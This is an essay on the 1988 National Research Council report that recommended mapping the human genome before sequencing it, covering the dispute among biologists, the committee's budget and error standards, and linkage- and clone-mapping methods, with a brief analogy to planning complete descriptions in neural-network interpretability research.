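# The 1988 National Research Council plan to map the human genome first and sequence it later, and what it suggests for interpretability research

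## The human genome in 1988 and the dispute over sequencing it

In February 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council, the advisory arm of the National Academy of Sciences, published a plan for studying all of human DNA. *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) recommended starting on maps of the DNA at once. Apart from trial runs, the much larger job of sequencing the DNA, or reading its roughly 3 billion chemical units in order, was to wait until someone had made it cheaper. The report temporarily settled a dispute that had begun when a few prominent biologists proposed to start sequencing and many of their colleagues became alarmed. Researchers who study the insides of artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots, face a similar decision about whether to attempt a complete description with the methods they have or improve the methods first.

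### DNA, genes and sequencing

DNA is a molecule of two long strands wound around each other. Each strand is a chain of nucleotides, which come in four kinds, written A, G, C and T. An A on one strand always sits opposite a T on the other, and a G opposite a C, so anyone who knows the order of one strand can work out the other. Human DNA is divided into chromosomes, each of which holds a single DNA molecule between about 50 million and 250 million nucleotides long. The human genome consists of one of each of the 24 kinds of chromosome (22 numbered ones plus X and Y).

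A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses as instructions, usually for making one protein. The cell copies the gene into a related molecule, RNA, cuts pieces out of the copy, and translates the rest, three nucleotides at a time, into the building blocks of the protein. The cell can discard most of the copy. The gene behind Duchenne muscular dystrophy is more than 2 million nucleotides long, and the trimmed RNA is about 17,000. The committee estimated that about 3 percent of the whole genome codes for protein. It assumed that an average protein needs about 1,000 nucleotides of code and that humans have about 100,000 genes, for a total of 100 million coding nucleotides. Biologists then believed that gene count, but it was far too high. Part of the rest of the genome switches genes on and off. Nobody knew what most of it did, and the committee said that much of it might do nothing.

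To work on a piece of DNA, a biologist needs many copies of it. The usual method is to insert the piece into a virus, a bacterium or a yeast cell, which copies it along with its own DNA as it multiplies. The resulting supply of identical pieces is called a clone.

Sequencing means determining the order of the nucleotides in DNA. Most laboratories in the 1980s used a method that Frederick Sanger's group in Cambridge, England, published in 1977. An enzyme builds new strands along the piece of DNA in four separate reactions, each containing a small amount of a defective version of one nucleotide. A strand stops growing wherever the enzyme adds a defective nucleotide. The reaction with defective A produces strands that end at every position where an A belongs, and the other three reactions do the same for their nucleotides. A slab of gel then sorts the strands by length, separating even those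 that differ by a single nucleotide, and a worker reads the sequence by noting which reaction produced each successive length. One gel gave 250 to 500 nucleotides of sequence. By 1987 the public database held a little over 2 million nucleotides of human sequence, about 0.07 percent of the genome, and the longest unbroken stretch was 150,000 nucleotides.

Maps are coarser than a sequence. A genetic linkage map orders markers on the DNA by how often parents pass them on together. A physical map orders landmarks or fragments by their position on the DNA molecule.

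### Three proposals

The idea of sequencing the entire human genome came partly from an attempt to recover a gift meant for a telescope. Robert Cook-Deegan, a physician who interviewed many of the people involved for the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, tells the story in *The Gene Wars*, in the chapters beginning with "Why Genetics?". The University of California at Santa Cruz had returned the $36 million gift after another foundation offered to pay for the whole telescope under its own name. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist and the university's chancellor, wanted the money back for biology and needed an ambitious project to propose. His own laboratory had purified a small virus whose 5,386 nucleotides Sanger later sequenced, and the human genome is more than half a million times as long.

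Sinsheimer's colleagues invited a group of specialists to Santa Cruz on 24 and 25 May 1985, for the first meeting held on the subject. The specialists judged a complete sequence out of reach without large advances in technology, and did not endorse a crash programme. They recommended a linkage map, a physical map, and work on faster and cheaper sequencing, with the early sequencing aimed at regions of known interest. The committee would favour the same order of work three years later. No donor came forward for Sinsheimer's institute, but one of his guests, Walter Gilbert of Harvard, took up the idea. Gilbert had shared a Nobel Prize with Sanger for inventing a different sequencing method. Two days after the meeting, he wrote that the most rewarding 1 percent of the sequence should come first, the next 10 percent after it, and the least informative 90 percent last. He expected the three stages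 to take about equally long, because sequencing would get faster.

The Department of Energy came to the idea differently, through a duty it had inherited from the atomic bomb project to study what radiation does to living things. In December 1984 it paid for a meeting on whether the new DNA methods could detect inherited mutations among the families of survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which they could not. In October 1985 Charles DeLisi, who ran the department's biology office, was reading a draft report to Congress on the same problem when he thought of sequencing the genome outright. David Smith, his deputy in the planning, warned him that biologists would call it drudgery and would rather study the genes they cared about. DeLisi replied that there would be some grind, and that the choice was whether to spread it over thirty years or do it in ten.

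By May 1986 DeLisi had a two-phase plan. The department would spend five or six years making physical maps and developing automated sequencing and better computer analysis, and would sequence the whole genome only if all of that succeeded. The plan also gave the department's national laboratories work other than weapons, and the geneticist David Botstein called it a "program for unemployed bomb-makers". Cook-Deegan writes in *The Human Genome Project*, a study of how the federal programmes came about, that DeLisi lost goodwill among biologists because his plan included very little about linkage maps and little about organisms other than humans.

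Most biologists first encountered the idea of sequencing the human genome in *Science* on 7 March 1986, in an article by Renato Dulbecco, a Nobel laureate and the president of the Salk Institute. Dulbecco wanted a reference sequence for studying cancer. Tumours develop through changes in the DNA of body cells, and researchers need a standard against which to recognise those changes. Mouse researchers have some 150 inbred strains of known genetic make-up, but humans cannot be bred that way. By Dulbecco's own account, his argument involved some hand-waving, and many readers could not see how the sequence would lead to cures.

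### Cold Spring Harbor, June 1986

The dispute became public at a symposium of more than 300 geneticists and molecular biologists at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island, which Cook-Deegan describes in The Gene Wars (*Early Skirmishes*). On 3 June, Gilbert and Paul Berg, another Nobel laureate, chaired an extra evening session on the genome. Gilbert pointed out that the world's laboratories were adding about 2 million nucleotides of sequence a year, and that at that rate, sequencing the human genome would take more than a thousand years. A dedicated effort might need 30,000 person-years and, at a dollar a nucleotide, would cost $3 billion.

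That figure stunned the audience, and Berg never managed to bring the discussion back to the science. Botstein warned that a project on the scale of the Space Shuttle would indenture biologists, especially young ones, to work they had not chosen. He said that if Lewis and Clark had mapped the American West a millimetre at a time, they would still be somewhere in North Dakota. The audience applauded loudly, but Gilbert then said that Botstein was basically right, and repeated his own proposal to start with the informative 1 percent. The two men were closer on the science than the applause suggests. The audience was divided mostly over who would pay and whether a few large centres would come to decide what everyone else worked on. Maxine Singer of the Carnegie Institution granted that everyone would like to have the sequence, and said that "the important question is the route we take in getting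 it".

Seven weeks later the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of genetics, held a public forum near Washington. Participants agreed that the first phase should produce maps and better technology, and that sequencing should follow if a review along the way supported it. Leroy Hood, whose laboratory at the California Institute of Technology was building automated sequencing machines, told them that massive sequencing was premature.

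The originators disagreed about whether the decision to map first was scientific or political. Dulbecco saw it as an ordinary reformulation of an extreme proposal, while Gilbert called it a step backward. Sinsheimer thought that the maps were stepping stones to the sequence, and that others had moved them to the front of the programme mainly to win support. In Cook-Deegan's reading, the broader programme served both political and scientific purposes, since it brought in geneticists who did not care about the full sequence and would still have produced something useful if the advocates of sequencing turned out to be wrong. That seems right. Part of the case for mapping first was therefore about holding a coalition together, and that part does not carry over to a field with different politics.

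### The Alberts committee

The National Research Council took up the question in August 1986, with money from a private foundation in St. Louis. This was a risk for the project's advocates, because a lukewarm verdict would probably have stopped it at every agency for years. The council chose as chairman Bruce Alberts, a molecular biologist in San Francisco who had taken no position on the genome but had recently published an editorial against big science in biology. The committee included two sceptics, Botstein and Shirley Tilghman, and three advocates, Gilbert, Hood, and James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. The other members included medical geneticists, two people based in Europe, and several who by the committee's own account arrived with "little prior knowledge" of the state of mapping and sequencing. Alberts and his staff postponed all discussion of policy and spent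 the early meetings, from December 1986, hearing testimony from people who did the laboratory work.

Gilbert soon left the committee. The National Research Council's preface thanks him for his part in the discussion during "an initial period" but gives no reason for his departure. According to Cook-Deegan, he resigned to avoid a conflict of interest because he was founding Genome Corporation, a company that would map and sequence the genome privately, sell clones and charge for access to the data. The Gene Wars dates the company's announcement to February 1987 in one chapter and to "spring 1987" in an earlier one. The company never raised its capital. Shortly before Gilbert left, the committee was joined by Maynard Olson, who was making a physical map of yeast and could explain from experience why schemes that looked elegant on paper tended to fail in the laboratory. By the end of the March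 meeting, the sceptics had come to support a genome project with redefined goals.

Fifteen people signed the final report, and their agreement impressed Congress. That agreement doesn't make the advice wrong, but it is slightly weaker evidence than fifteen independent opinions would have been. The consensus formed partly because Gilbert, the most determined advocate of fast sequencing, had left. Several members had felt that his assertiveness was blocking agreement. While Alberts chaired the committee, he also contributed to a statement by a society of biochemists that a massive effort to sequence the genome could not be justified at the time. In addition, a programme of maps and new technology suited the work that Botstein, Olson and Hood were already doing.

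### The objections on record

Biologists broadly agreed by then that a physical map was worth having. About the sequence the committee recorded three reservations, and answered each.

One objection was that at most 5 percent of the genome codes for protein, so most of the effort would go into nucleotides of no apparent significance. The alternative was to sequence only cDNA, the DNA copies that biologists make from the trimmed RNA of active genes. The committee conceded the point for the present and expected most human sequencing in the next few years to be of cDNA. But it also expected that by the time anyone sequenced on a massive scale, sequencing would be so cheap that sorting the coding parts from the rest would cost more than sequencing everything. This answer depends entirely on a forecast about price, so it supports waiting as much as it supports the complete sequence. Another answer,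 which does not depend on price, is that sequencing only cDNA would miss the DNA that regulates genes. Two researchers had compared 3,500 nucleotides of a regulatory region in two species of fruit fly and found more than 50 short blocks that evolution had left unchanged, most of them probably sites where proteins attach to control the gene.

Critics also doubted that anybody could use so much data. The committee conceded that the function of the vast majority of genes would remain unknown for decades after the sequence was complete, but held that a catalogue of genes would still be worth having. For example, a scientist who studies how cells respond to a certain signalling molecule could pick out every gene whose sequence suggests a protein that binds that molecule, make antibodies to each of those proteins, and test them one by one. This works only because someone has already studied a few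 such proteins closely enough to know what their genes look like.

The last reservation was that the project could take money from research on how genes work. The committee responded with two conditions. The project must have its own funds, and it must include the mouse, yeast and other organisms on which biologists can do the experiments needed to interpret the human sequence. Congress would decide whether the funds were new.

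### The question for neural networks

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, such as a sentence being in French; researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. Decomposition means splitting the activations or weights into parts that a person can try to understand one at a time. One well-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for the purpose. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it.

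Some interpretability research answers a single question about a network, much as a geneticist in 1986 might have looked for a single disease gene. A more ambitious aim is to describe all the parts of a network and what they do. Anyone who has a copy of a network can already print every weight in it, so the expensive step is finding the right parts, not sequencing, which worried the biologists at Cold Spring Harbor. Researchers can either try to find all the parts with today's decomposition methods or spend first on better methods and limited trials, as the committee advised for the genome.

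## What the committee recommended

### Three options for sequencing

The committee considered three approaches to sequencing the human genome. The first was to begin large-scale sequencing immediately with existing technology, in one or a few large centres, perhaps under a new institute with orders to finish as quickly as possible. Gilbert had wanted something close to this. The second was to start by funding better methods of cloning, sequencing and analysing DNA, along with pilot projects to give laboratories experience of sequencing on a larger scale. The third was to make no special effort and let the sequence accumulate from research funded by ordinary grants.

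The National Research Council committee rejected making no special effort because it expected that ordinary research would not produce a complete sequence within 20 years, if ever. It rejected immediate large-scale sequencing because the work was too slow and, at $1 to $2 a nucleotide, too expensive. The remaining option was to develop the technology and run pilot projects. Making no special effort would be a mistake for as long as biologists wanted the sequence, but the case against large-scale sequencing would weaken as sequencing became cheaper.

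The committee had further reasons for avoiding one or a few large centres. Unlike a big physics machine, a genome can be divided among laboratories, by chromosome or part of a chromosome. Several smaller centres with the same goals would also compete, and funders could then move money to the best of them. The committee limited this advice to the present, and expected the project to need dedicated production units once the methods had matured.

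### Work to start at once

The first item was a genetic linkage map. Its markers are places where people's DNA differs, and most of those used at the time were detected with restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at a particular short sequence. If one person has that sequence at a given place and another lacks it, the enzyme cuts the first person's DNA into two short fragments and leaves the second person's as one long fragment. Geneticists can follow these fragments through three generations of a family and count how often parents pass on two markers together. Two markers are one centimorgan apart if they are separated in about 1 percent of transmissions from parent to child. In humans, this distance is about 1 million nucleotides on average.

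The committee wanted a fully connected linkage map with an average resolution of 1 centimorgan. That would take a few thousand new markers, several years and about $40 million. Linkage mapping came first because its methods were further advanced than those of physical mapping, and the committee thought much of the remaining work was applying them on a larger scale.

Physical mapping was less ready. The longest complete physical map was of the bacterium *E. coli*, whose genome is 1/640 the size of the human one. Biologists had studied *E. coli* intensively for 40 years and had located about 1,000 genes on its chromosome, while a stretch of human DNA of the same length contained, on average, one known gene. To put clones in order, a laboratory typically cut each one with restriction enzymes, recorded the lengths of the fragments, and used a computer to find clones whose patterns partly matched,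 since those probably overlapped. The work went quickly at first and then slowed down, leaving many gaps. The committee warned that isolating the last 10 to 15 percent of the clones might cost as much as isolating all the others.

The committee nevertheless wanted laboratories to start mapping large genomes immediately and on a substantial scale. "Many approaches that seem ideal in theory fail for reasons that cannot be foreseen," it wrote, adding that the daily pressure of practical problems drives people to develop useful technology. Olson had been making the same point from his experience with yeast.

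The committee applied this reasoning to sequencing as well. It recommended that pilot projects begin immediately, each aiming at about 1 million continuous nucleotides, nearly seven times the record for human DNA. A million nucleotides is only 1/3,000 of the genome, so the pilots could not contribute much to the complete sequence. They were meant to find out which step held up all the others. The committee suspected the step of cutting large clones into small ones and copying those, which nobody had automated. The National Research Council also listed questions that people could answer only by trying:

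- Would the many repeated sequences in human DNA make it impossible to fit the pieces together in one unique order?
- Would some stretches refuse to grow in a microbe?
- Would biologists recognise new genes correctly when they came across them?

The sequencing for one such pilot would have cost $1 million to $2 million at the time, or at most 1 percent of the committee's proposed annual budget.

The committee recommended awarding the remaining technology money as competitive grants lasting three to seven years. A project would qualify only if it had the potential to improve the scale or efficiency of mapping, sequencing or data analysis by a factor of 5 to 10. The rule came from Olson, who, according to The Gene Wars, had suggested a factor of 3 to 10 as the test of what counted as genome research. Sequencing a continuous million nucleotides might qualify, and so might an entirely new way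 of cloning DNA. Using standard methods to study a single interesting gene of 10,000 nucleotides would not. The rule gave reviewers a way to decide what belonged in the project, and it kept the new money from going to work that existing grants already supported.

Although the committee put off large-scale human sequencing, it gave high priority to sequencing three small genomes early on, those of yeast, a nematode worm and the fruit fly. By its figures, these are 0.5, 2 and 3 percent the size of the human genome, or about 15 million, 60 million and 90 million nucleotides. The yeast genome alone was about 100 times longer than the longest stretch of human DNA sequenced by then.

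### What the committee put off

The committee deferred only the sequencing of the whole human genome, until the technology had been developed and there was an adequate procedure for checking quality. It did not say what "developed" meant, or name a price per nucleotide or a speed at which sequencing should start. It wrote only that a decision on "bulk sequence data collection" would depend on how fast the new methods were developed. One task of the proposed Scientific Advisory Board, made up mostly of experts in the methods, was to advise on when to set up large sequencing efforts, so in effect the committee left the decision to the future judgement of people like its own members.

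The Department of Energy was a little more definite than the committee. *Mapping Our Genes* (1988), the Office of Technology Assessment's study for Congress, reports that the department was interested in a concerted sequencing programme only once the cost had fallen to tens of millions of dollars, or at most about three cents for each of the 3 billion nucleotides. Nobody in 1988 could know what price would turn out to be worth paying, but a stated figure allows outsiders to tell when it has been reached. The committee's report gave readers no such test, so an advocate and a sceptic could later have looked at the same sequencing machine and disagreed about whether the committee's condition had been met.

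In its chapter on mapping, the committee also "specifically recommends against a centrally imposed plan to proceed from lower to higher resolution". Its example was the proposal to finish the entire physical map before starting any pilot sequencing. Researchers naturally press ahead with the parts of a chromosome that interest them, and the committee wanted funders to encourage this. It expected pilot sequencing to begin with large regions of particular biological interest.

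The committee wanted the different kinds of map to be made in parallel, because each helps in building the others. Sequencing of major blocks could in principle begin as soon as the ordered clones covered any continuous part of a chromosome, so one region might be fully sequenced while another had only a few markers. Sequencing could start without a finished map, but most of the genome had to wait for better sequencing technology.

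### Money and dates

The committee asked for $200 million a year for 15 years, with the full amount starting in the third year. It gave a rough breakdown:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 1,200 people at $100,000 each, including supplies and other support | $120 million |
| Buildings and equipment | $55 million |
| Clone store, data centre, quality control and the advisory board | $25 million |

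About half of the 1,200 people would work in roughly ten medium-sized centres, and the rest in smaller groups. Each centre would bring together 3 to 10 research groups, preferably at a university. As construction declined, the staff could grow to about 1,500.

Over 15 years this comes to almost $3 billion, the amount that had caused the uproar when Gilbert mentioned it at Cold Spring Harbor. Gilbert's estimate covered only sequencing, while the committee's budget would also pay for maps, new technology and work on other organisms. The committee pointed out that each year's share was only about 3 percent of federal spending on biological research.

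The Gene Wars describes how the committee arrived at the annual figure. Botstein drew up budgets of $50 million, $100 million and $200 million a year. The project would end in 2025 on the smallest budget and in 2000 on the largest. Watson objected that people who want to seem reasonable choose the middle option, and he had a $500 million budget added. The members then went round the table and settled on something close to $200 million. The numbers were based partly on what working scientists had told the committee, but Botstein's group had also adjusted them to fit the number of people and laboratories that each budget could support. The $200 million was therefore not a calculation of what the sequence would cost.

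The timetable had three five-year periods. In each period, laboratories would take on mapping and sequencing five times as complex as in the period before, for the same money. The committee thought that a linkage map and several kinds of physical map could be complete within about five years, and the ordered clone collection within ten. The target for 2000 was for the sequencing centres together to be able to produce 1 billion nucleotides a year, at which point the committee considered completing the human sequence "realistic". This target is the closest the committee came to a numerical threshold, but it was a capacity the project should build, not a condition for starting.

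The target depended heavily on new technology. By the committee's figures, a skilled worker in a well-equipped laboratory could finish at most 100,000 nucleotides a year, so sequencing 1 billion a year would have taken 10,000 workers. The whole project was to employ no more than about 1,500. Two fivefold improvements would make each worker 25 times as productive and reduce the number needed to 400. At that rate, the human genome alone would take three years. The committee called two such improvements in a row "an ambitious undertaking", and without them the plan offered no affordable way to obtain the complete sequence.

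### One error in a thousand

The other condition for large-scale sequencing was quality control. The committee accepted an error rate of at most about one wrong nucleotide in a thousand in the first version of the sequence. Most careful workers could manage that. A few had achieved one error in 5,000, but only by attending to nearly every nucleotide, which slowed them down. Errors arose when neighbouring bands on a gel merged, when people guessed at unclear stretches or mistyped the result into a computer, and when the microbes that copied the DNA altered it.

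Exons are the parts of a gene that remain after the cell has trimmed the RNA, and the committee took their average length to be 200 nucleotides. At one error per thousand nucleotides, about one exon in five would contain a mistake. The committee estimated that an average protein needs 1,000 coding nucleotides, so the typical gene would have one mistake in its code. Most sequencing errors add or drop a nucleotide. Because the cell reads its code in groups of three, such an error shifts every group that follows, and a biologist looking at the sequence may not notice that the stretch codes for protein.

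The committee called an error rate of 0.1 percent tolerable because most errors would fall outside the coding parts, computer programs could detect some of those inside them, and scientists who cared about a particular gene would eventually correct the rest. It also noted that two people's DNA differs at about 1 percent of positions, so the error rate looked small by comparison. Geneticists now put the difference at roughly 0.1 percent, about a tenth of that estimate, so a sequence that only just met the standard would contain about as many errors as there are real differences between two people. It could still have served as a catalogue of genes, with users correcting the remaining errors, but it would have been a poor reference for studying individual mutations, which is what Dulbecco wanted it for.

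To enforce the standard, the committee suggested that an outside group, working like the Bureau of Standards, resequence a small fraction of what each laboratory submitted. Ideally the check would use a different kind of experiment from the one that produced the sequence. For instance, the checker could use the submitted sequence to predict where a restriction enzyme will cut the DNA, then cut the actual DNA with that enzyme, measure the fragments on a gel and compare them with the prediction. This test is good at revealing a missing piece or two pieces joined in the wrong order. It will miss most single wrong nucleotides, because such an error shows up only if it creates or destroys a place where the enzyme cuts. Resequencing would have to catch those, but it may repeat the original error if the method caused it.

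### What each side gained and gave up

Supporters of the complete sequence, such as Watson, got a commitment in principle. The committee called the sequence the "ultimate goal" and wanted a special programme with its own funding, well above the roughly $30 million the two federal agencies were then spending. In return, the supporters accepted that nobody would start sequencing the whole genome soon and that there would be no central institute. Hood gave up very little, because he already thought massive sequencing was premature.

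The committee's plan protected the sceptics from most of what had alarmed them at Cold Spring Harbor. The project would have its own funds, panels of other scientists would award the grants, and small laboratories could apply. Alberts had helped a society of biochemists with a statement opposing "one or a few large centers" for mapping or sequencing, and his committee recommended against such centers in almost the same words. The report also made the complete sequence a national goal, and the sceptics Botstein and Tilghman signed it.

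The old complaint that sequencing was drudgery also became an argument for the project. The committee wrote that producing sequence is "ideally an exercise of production, not of research". Individual laboratories were already spending time sequencing the few genes they needed, and efficient centres could one day do that routine work for them.

The lack of a price threshold probably helped the two sides agree. A member who wanted the sequence by 2000 and a member who doubted it would ever be worth the money could both accept "when the technology is ready", but they might well have quarrelled over a threshold of ten cents a nucleotide. Cook-Deegan doesn't say whether anyone proposed a number.

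### A second opinion and the first reactions

The Office of Technology Assessment published its study in April 1988, two months after the committee's report. Its staff agreed with the committee about maps, databases, better technology and pilot projects. But the committee had decided that the whole genome should be sequenced and left only the date open, while the Office considered it an open question whether a massive, concerted sequencing effort was warranted at all. Pilot projects on other organisms, small human chromosomes or regions of special interest would first have to show that such an effort was efficient and made scientific sense. If the results were disappointing, the project could end with the maps, whereas the committee's plan would only delay sequencing.

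The Office of Technology Assessment also doubted that there was a single "Human Genome Project". It saw a collection of projects at different stages and thought the name had provoked an unnecessary fight, since no agency had committed to massive sequencing. The committee had insisted on new funds, but the office expected genome spending to come at the expense of fields such as neuroscience and cancer research, because the same agencies paid for all of them.

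The two groups nearly agreed on the total. The congressional study estimated $47 million for the first year, rising to $228 million in the fifth. Advisers to the U.S. Department of Energy had already recommended $40 million, rising to $200 million over five years, in the department's *Human Genome Project*, which also listed a physical map among the goals for the first five to seven years. The match between these estimates is less impressive than it looks because the people involved had been attending the same meetings for two years, and Hood served both on the committee and on the advisory panel for the congressional study.

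The weakest part of the committee's advice was about who should lead the project. A majority wanted a single lead agency but would not say which, although the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy were already competing for the role. *The Gene Wars* reports that the members had never held a meeting about it, and that a former head of a science agency who reviewed the draft was "appalled" by this part. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that choosing one agency would set off a long battle among agencies and congressional committees. Congress ignored the recommendation, and both agencies kept their programmes.

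Journalists who covered the report's release on 11 February 1988 mostly wrote about the money and the endorsement. The Los Angeles Times, in *$3-Billion Effort to Map Every Human Gene Sought*, reported that the request came a week before President Reagan was due to propose his last budget. Botstein, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Biologists want to try their hand at breaking the genetic code* (1988), saw the report as significant because biologists now generally agreed the work was worthwhile, but the article described funding from Congress as far from certain.

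Press coverage simplified the committee's advice. The headline of The Scientist's *NAS Report* included the words "Full Speed Ahead On Human Gene Sequencing", which obscured the advice to wait. In the extract below it, the committee said that the necessary capabilities did not yet exist. A year later, Time's *The Gene Hunt* described a project that would first map the genome and then, as technology improved, sequence all of it. It left out the pilots and the committee's warning against a fixed order. Time also credited the report with shifting opinion in the project's favor. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate who had said in 1986 that he shivered at the thought of the project, now supported it. Botstein was still wary, and told the magazine that scientists should be ready to "slap it down if it becomes a monster".

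Within about two weeks of the report's release, James Wyngaarden, the director of the National Institutes of Health, held a planning meeting based on it, which many of the committee's members attended. In March the chairman of the House subcommittee that funded the institutes cited the report's budget figures at a hearing. In 1990 the institutes and the Department of Energy issued their first joint five-year plan (U.S. Department of Energy, 1990). They presented it as an update of the two 1988 reports, with more specific goals because nearly every technology had improved since then. Burris, Cook-Deegan and Alberts (1998) wrote in *The Human Genome Project after a decade* that the committee's report had provided the basis for the joint plan. They were judging their own work, since Burris and Alberts had run the committee and Cook-Deegan had directed the congressional study, but the 1990 plan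 supports their account.

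## What the maps were for, and whether the sequence needed them

The National Research Council committee gave two reasons for starting with maps. They would be "useful in their own right", mainly for finding disease genes. An ordered clone collection was also "a prerequisite to most methods of sequencing the genome", because laboratories would sequence the DNA in the clones. The first reason would justify paying for the maps even if nobody ever sequenced the genome. Starting with them also wouldn't delay the sequence if nobody could sequence the genome without them.

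### How families reveal the position of a gene

A geneticist who studies an inherited disease often doesn't know what the faulty gene does. They can still locate the gene by linkage mapping, which involves looking for a marker that children tend to inherit along with the disease.

People carry two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent. When the body makes a sperm or egg cell, the two copies line up and exchange matching segments, and the cell receives one chromosome that combines parts of both. An exchange at a point between a marker and a disease gene separates the versions that the parent carried on the same chromosome. The farther apart the marker and the gene are, the more often this happens. The recombination fraction, θ, is the share of sperm or egg cells in which those versions have been separated. It is close to 0 when the marker and the gene are near neighbours and 0.5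 when they are on different chromosomes.

A parent is informative only if they carry two different versions of both the marker and the gene. The geneticist must also know which versions are on the same chromosome, which usually requires data from the grandparents. Each child of such a parent then counts as one meiosis (the cell division that makes sperm and eggs) and is either recombinant or not.

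Suppose that k of n meioses are recombinant. The lod score (for "logarithm of the odds") compares the probability of this result at some value of θ with its probability if the marker and the gene are unlinked:

Z(θ) = log₁₀ [ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / 0.5ⁿ ]

The geneticist calculates Z for a range of values of θ and takes the highest Z. With ten meioses and no recombinants, the best value of θ is 0, the ratio is 1,024 and Z is 3.01. *The appropriate threshold for declaring linkage when allowing sex-specific recombination rates* (Lander and Lincoln, 1988) gives 3.0 as the score above which human geneticists declared linkage. The committee likewise put the practical minimum at ten sperm or egg cells, or five children if both parents are informative.

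A single recombinant greatly weakens the evidence for linkage. *Classical Linkage Mapping*, a 1992 explainer in the magazine *Los Alamos Science*, describes a family with one recombinant among eight children. The best estimate of θ is 1/8, the odds in favour of linkage are about 12.6 to 1, and Z is only 1.1. With ten children, one recombinant would cut the odds from 1,024 to 1 to about 40 to 1. Few human families are large enough to reach a score of 3 on their own, but geneticists can add the scores of different families. The University of Washington's *Pedigree-based Gene Mapping* gives the convention that a total above 3 shows linkage and a total below −2 rules it out.

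The test requires odds of 1,000 to 1 because most markers are not linked to any given gene. It comes from *Sequential tests for the detection of linkage* (Morton, 1955). In a recollection published by the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG, 2019), Newton Morton put the chance that two random places in the human genome are linked at about 5 percent. Multiplying those prior odds of 1 to 19 by 1,000 to 1 gives about 53 to 1, so roughly one claim in 50 would be false at the threshold. If only 2 percent of pairs are linked, about one in 20 would be false. With a much lower threshold, journals would have published many more disease genes mapped to the wrong places.

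To turn recombination fractions into a map, the geneticist first works out the order of the loci. In the Los Alamos example, A and C separate in 16 percent of meioses, C and B in 13 percent, and A and B in 25 percent, so C must lie between A and B. The two shorter intervals add up to 29 percent rather than 25 because when two exchanges occur between A and B, they cancel out and go unseen. J. B. S. Haldane's 1919 formula corrects for this. If exchanges fall at random along the chromosome, the true distance is x = −½ ln(1 − 2θ), where θ is the recombination fraction and x is in units of 100 centimorgans. The corrected distances are 20, 15 and 35 centimorgans, so the two shorter intervals now add up to the longer one.

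The order of the markers is reliable, but these distances are only loosely related to lengths of DNA, because exchanges are much more common in some places than in others. A centimorgan averages about a million nucleotides, but according to *Classical Linkage Mapping* it can be as short as 100,000 or as long as 10 million.

Linkage also becomes less useful at close range, where recombinants are rare. In the 1980s geneticists around the world shared DNA from 40 large families, kept in Paris, which contained about 600 chromosome sets inherited by children. Even if all 600 were informative, a geneticist would expect only six recombinants between two markers 1 centimorgan apart. Families with a particular disease are scarcer, and the University of Washington notes that family studies seldom locate a gene more closely than 5 centimorgans. That is about 5 million nucleotides, or more than 150 genes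 by the committee's count. To find the right one, a laboratory has to examine the DNA itself.

### Why clone maps have gaps

A laboratory can examine a region's DNA quickly if it already has clones of the whole region in order. *Physical Mapping*, from the same issue of the Los Alamos magazine, calls putting the clones in order "a one-dimensional jigsaw puzzle". The laboratory breaks many copies of the genome at random places, so that the pieces overlap, and clones the pieces. It then cuts each clone with restriction enzymes, lists the fragment lengths as the clone's fingerprint, and looks for clones whose fingerprints partly match.

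Unrelated clones can also share lengths by coincidence. Many laboratories used cosmid clones, which hold about 40,000 nucleotides of inserted DNA, according to the Human Genome Project Information Archive. Holding the human genome five times over would take 375,000 cosmids, which make about 70 billion pairs. If unrelated clones looked alike only once in a million comparisons, the computer would still report 70,000 false overlaps. To avoid these, the laboratory has to require a large overlap, sometimes half the length of a clone, and it then misses many smaller genuine overlaps.

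In 1988 the mathematicians Eric Lander and Michael Waterman worked out how many gaps to expect. Let N be the number of clones, c the number of times they cover the genome, and t the share of its length that a clone must have in common with its neighbour before anyone can recognise the overlap. On average, c clones start within the length of any one clone. The chance that none starts early enough to overlap recognisably is therefore e^(−c(1−t)), and the expected number of separate groups, or islands, is

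N × e^(−c(1−t))

For 375,000 cosmids at fivefold coverage, this gives about 31,000 islands if two clones must share half their length for the overlap to be detected, about 6,900 if they must share a fifth, and about 2,500 if any overlap can be detected. In all three cases, the clones contain more than 99 percent of the genome. Most of the gaps in the first two cases are therefore between clones that do overlap, but the fingerprints are too crude to show it.

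The formula assumes that clones come from random places and are all the same length. The web page *Physical Mapping Calculators* applies the formula and warns users to expect slower progress than it predicts, because the formula ignores repeated sequences and clones that join unrelated pieces of DNA. The committee knew about some of these problems. Some human DNA does not survive well in bacteria, which leaves gaps that more random clones will not fill. The yeast, worm and *E. coli* genomes, which laboratories were already mapping by fingerprints, also contain few of the repeated sequences common in human DNA.

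Longer clones reduce the number of pieces. In 1987 Olson's laboratory reported that yeast could copy artificial chromosomes carrying human fragments of up to 500,000 nucleotides, ten times the limit in bacteria. The committee called this promising but thought it was too early to know whether the fragments would remain stable.

*Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* compared mapping the genome to making a map of the United States from satellite pictures and local property surveys. The pictures cover the whole country in little detail, and the detailed surveys are very hard to join up across lakes and deserts. In 1988 geneticists had microscope images of whole chromosomes, which showed nothing smaller than about 10 million nucleotides, and maps of short stretches of DNA made by cutting it with enzymes. Until a few years earlier, they had almost nothing in between. New enzymes that cut human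 DNA at widely spaced sites, and gels that could separate very long fragments, were just starting to fill the gap.

### What the maps produced before the sequence existed

Geneticists located the gene for Huntington's disease in 1983 and the one for cystic fibrosis in 1985. A few years earlier, nobody had known where either gene was, or whether all the families with each disease had faults in the same gene. The committee cited both discoveries as evidence that linkage mapping worked.

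Isolating the genes took longer. Researchers isolated the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, which Cook-Deegan describes as the first time geneticists located a gene by linkage and then isolated it. They had already isolated a few other disease genes by position, but they had other clues to where those genes were. For example, the inheritance pattern of Duchenne muscular dystrophy showed that its gene was on the X chromosome, and some patients were visibly missing a piece of that chromosome. Researchers didn't isolate the Huntington's gene until 1993, ten years after they had located it.

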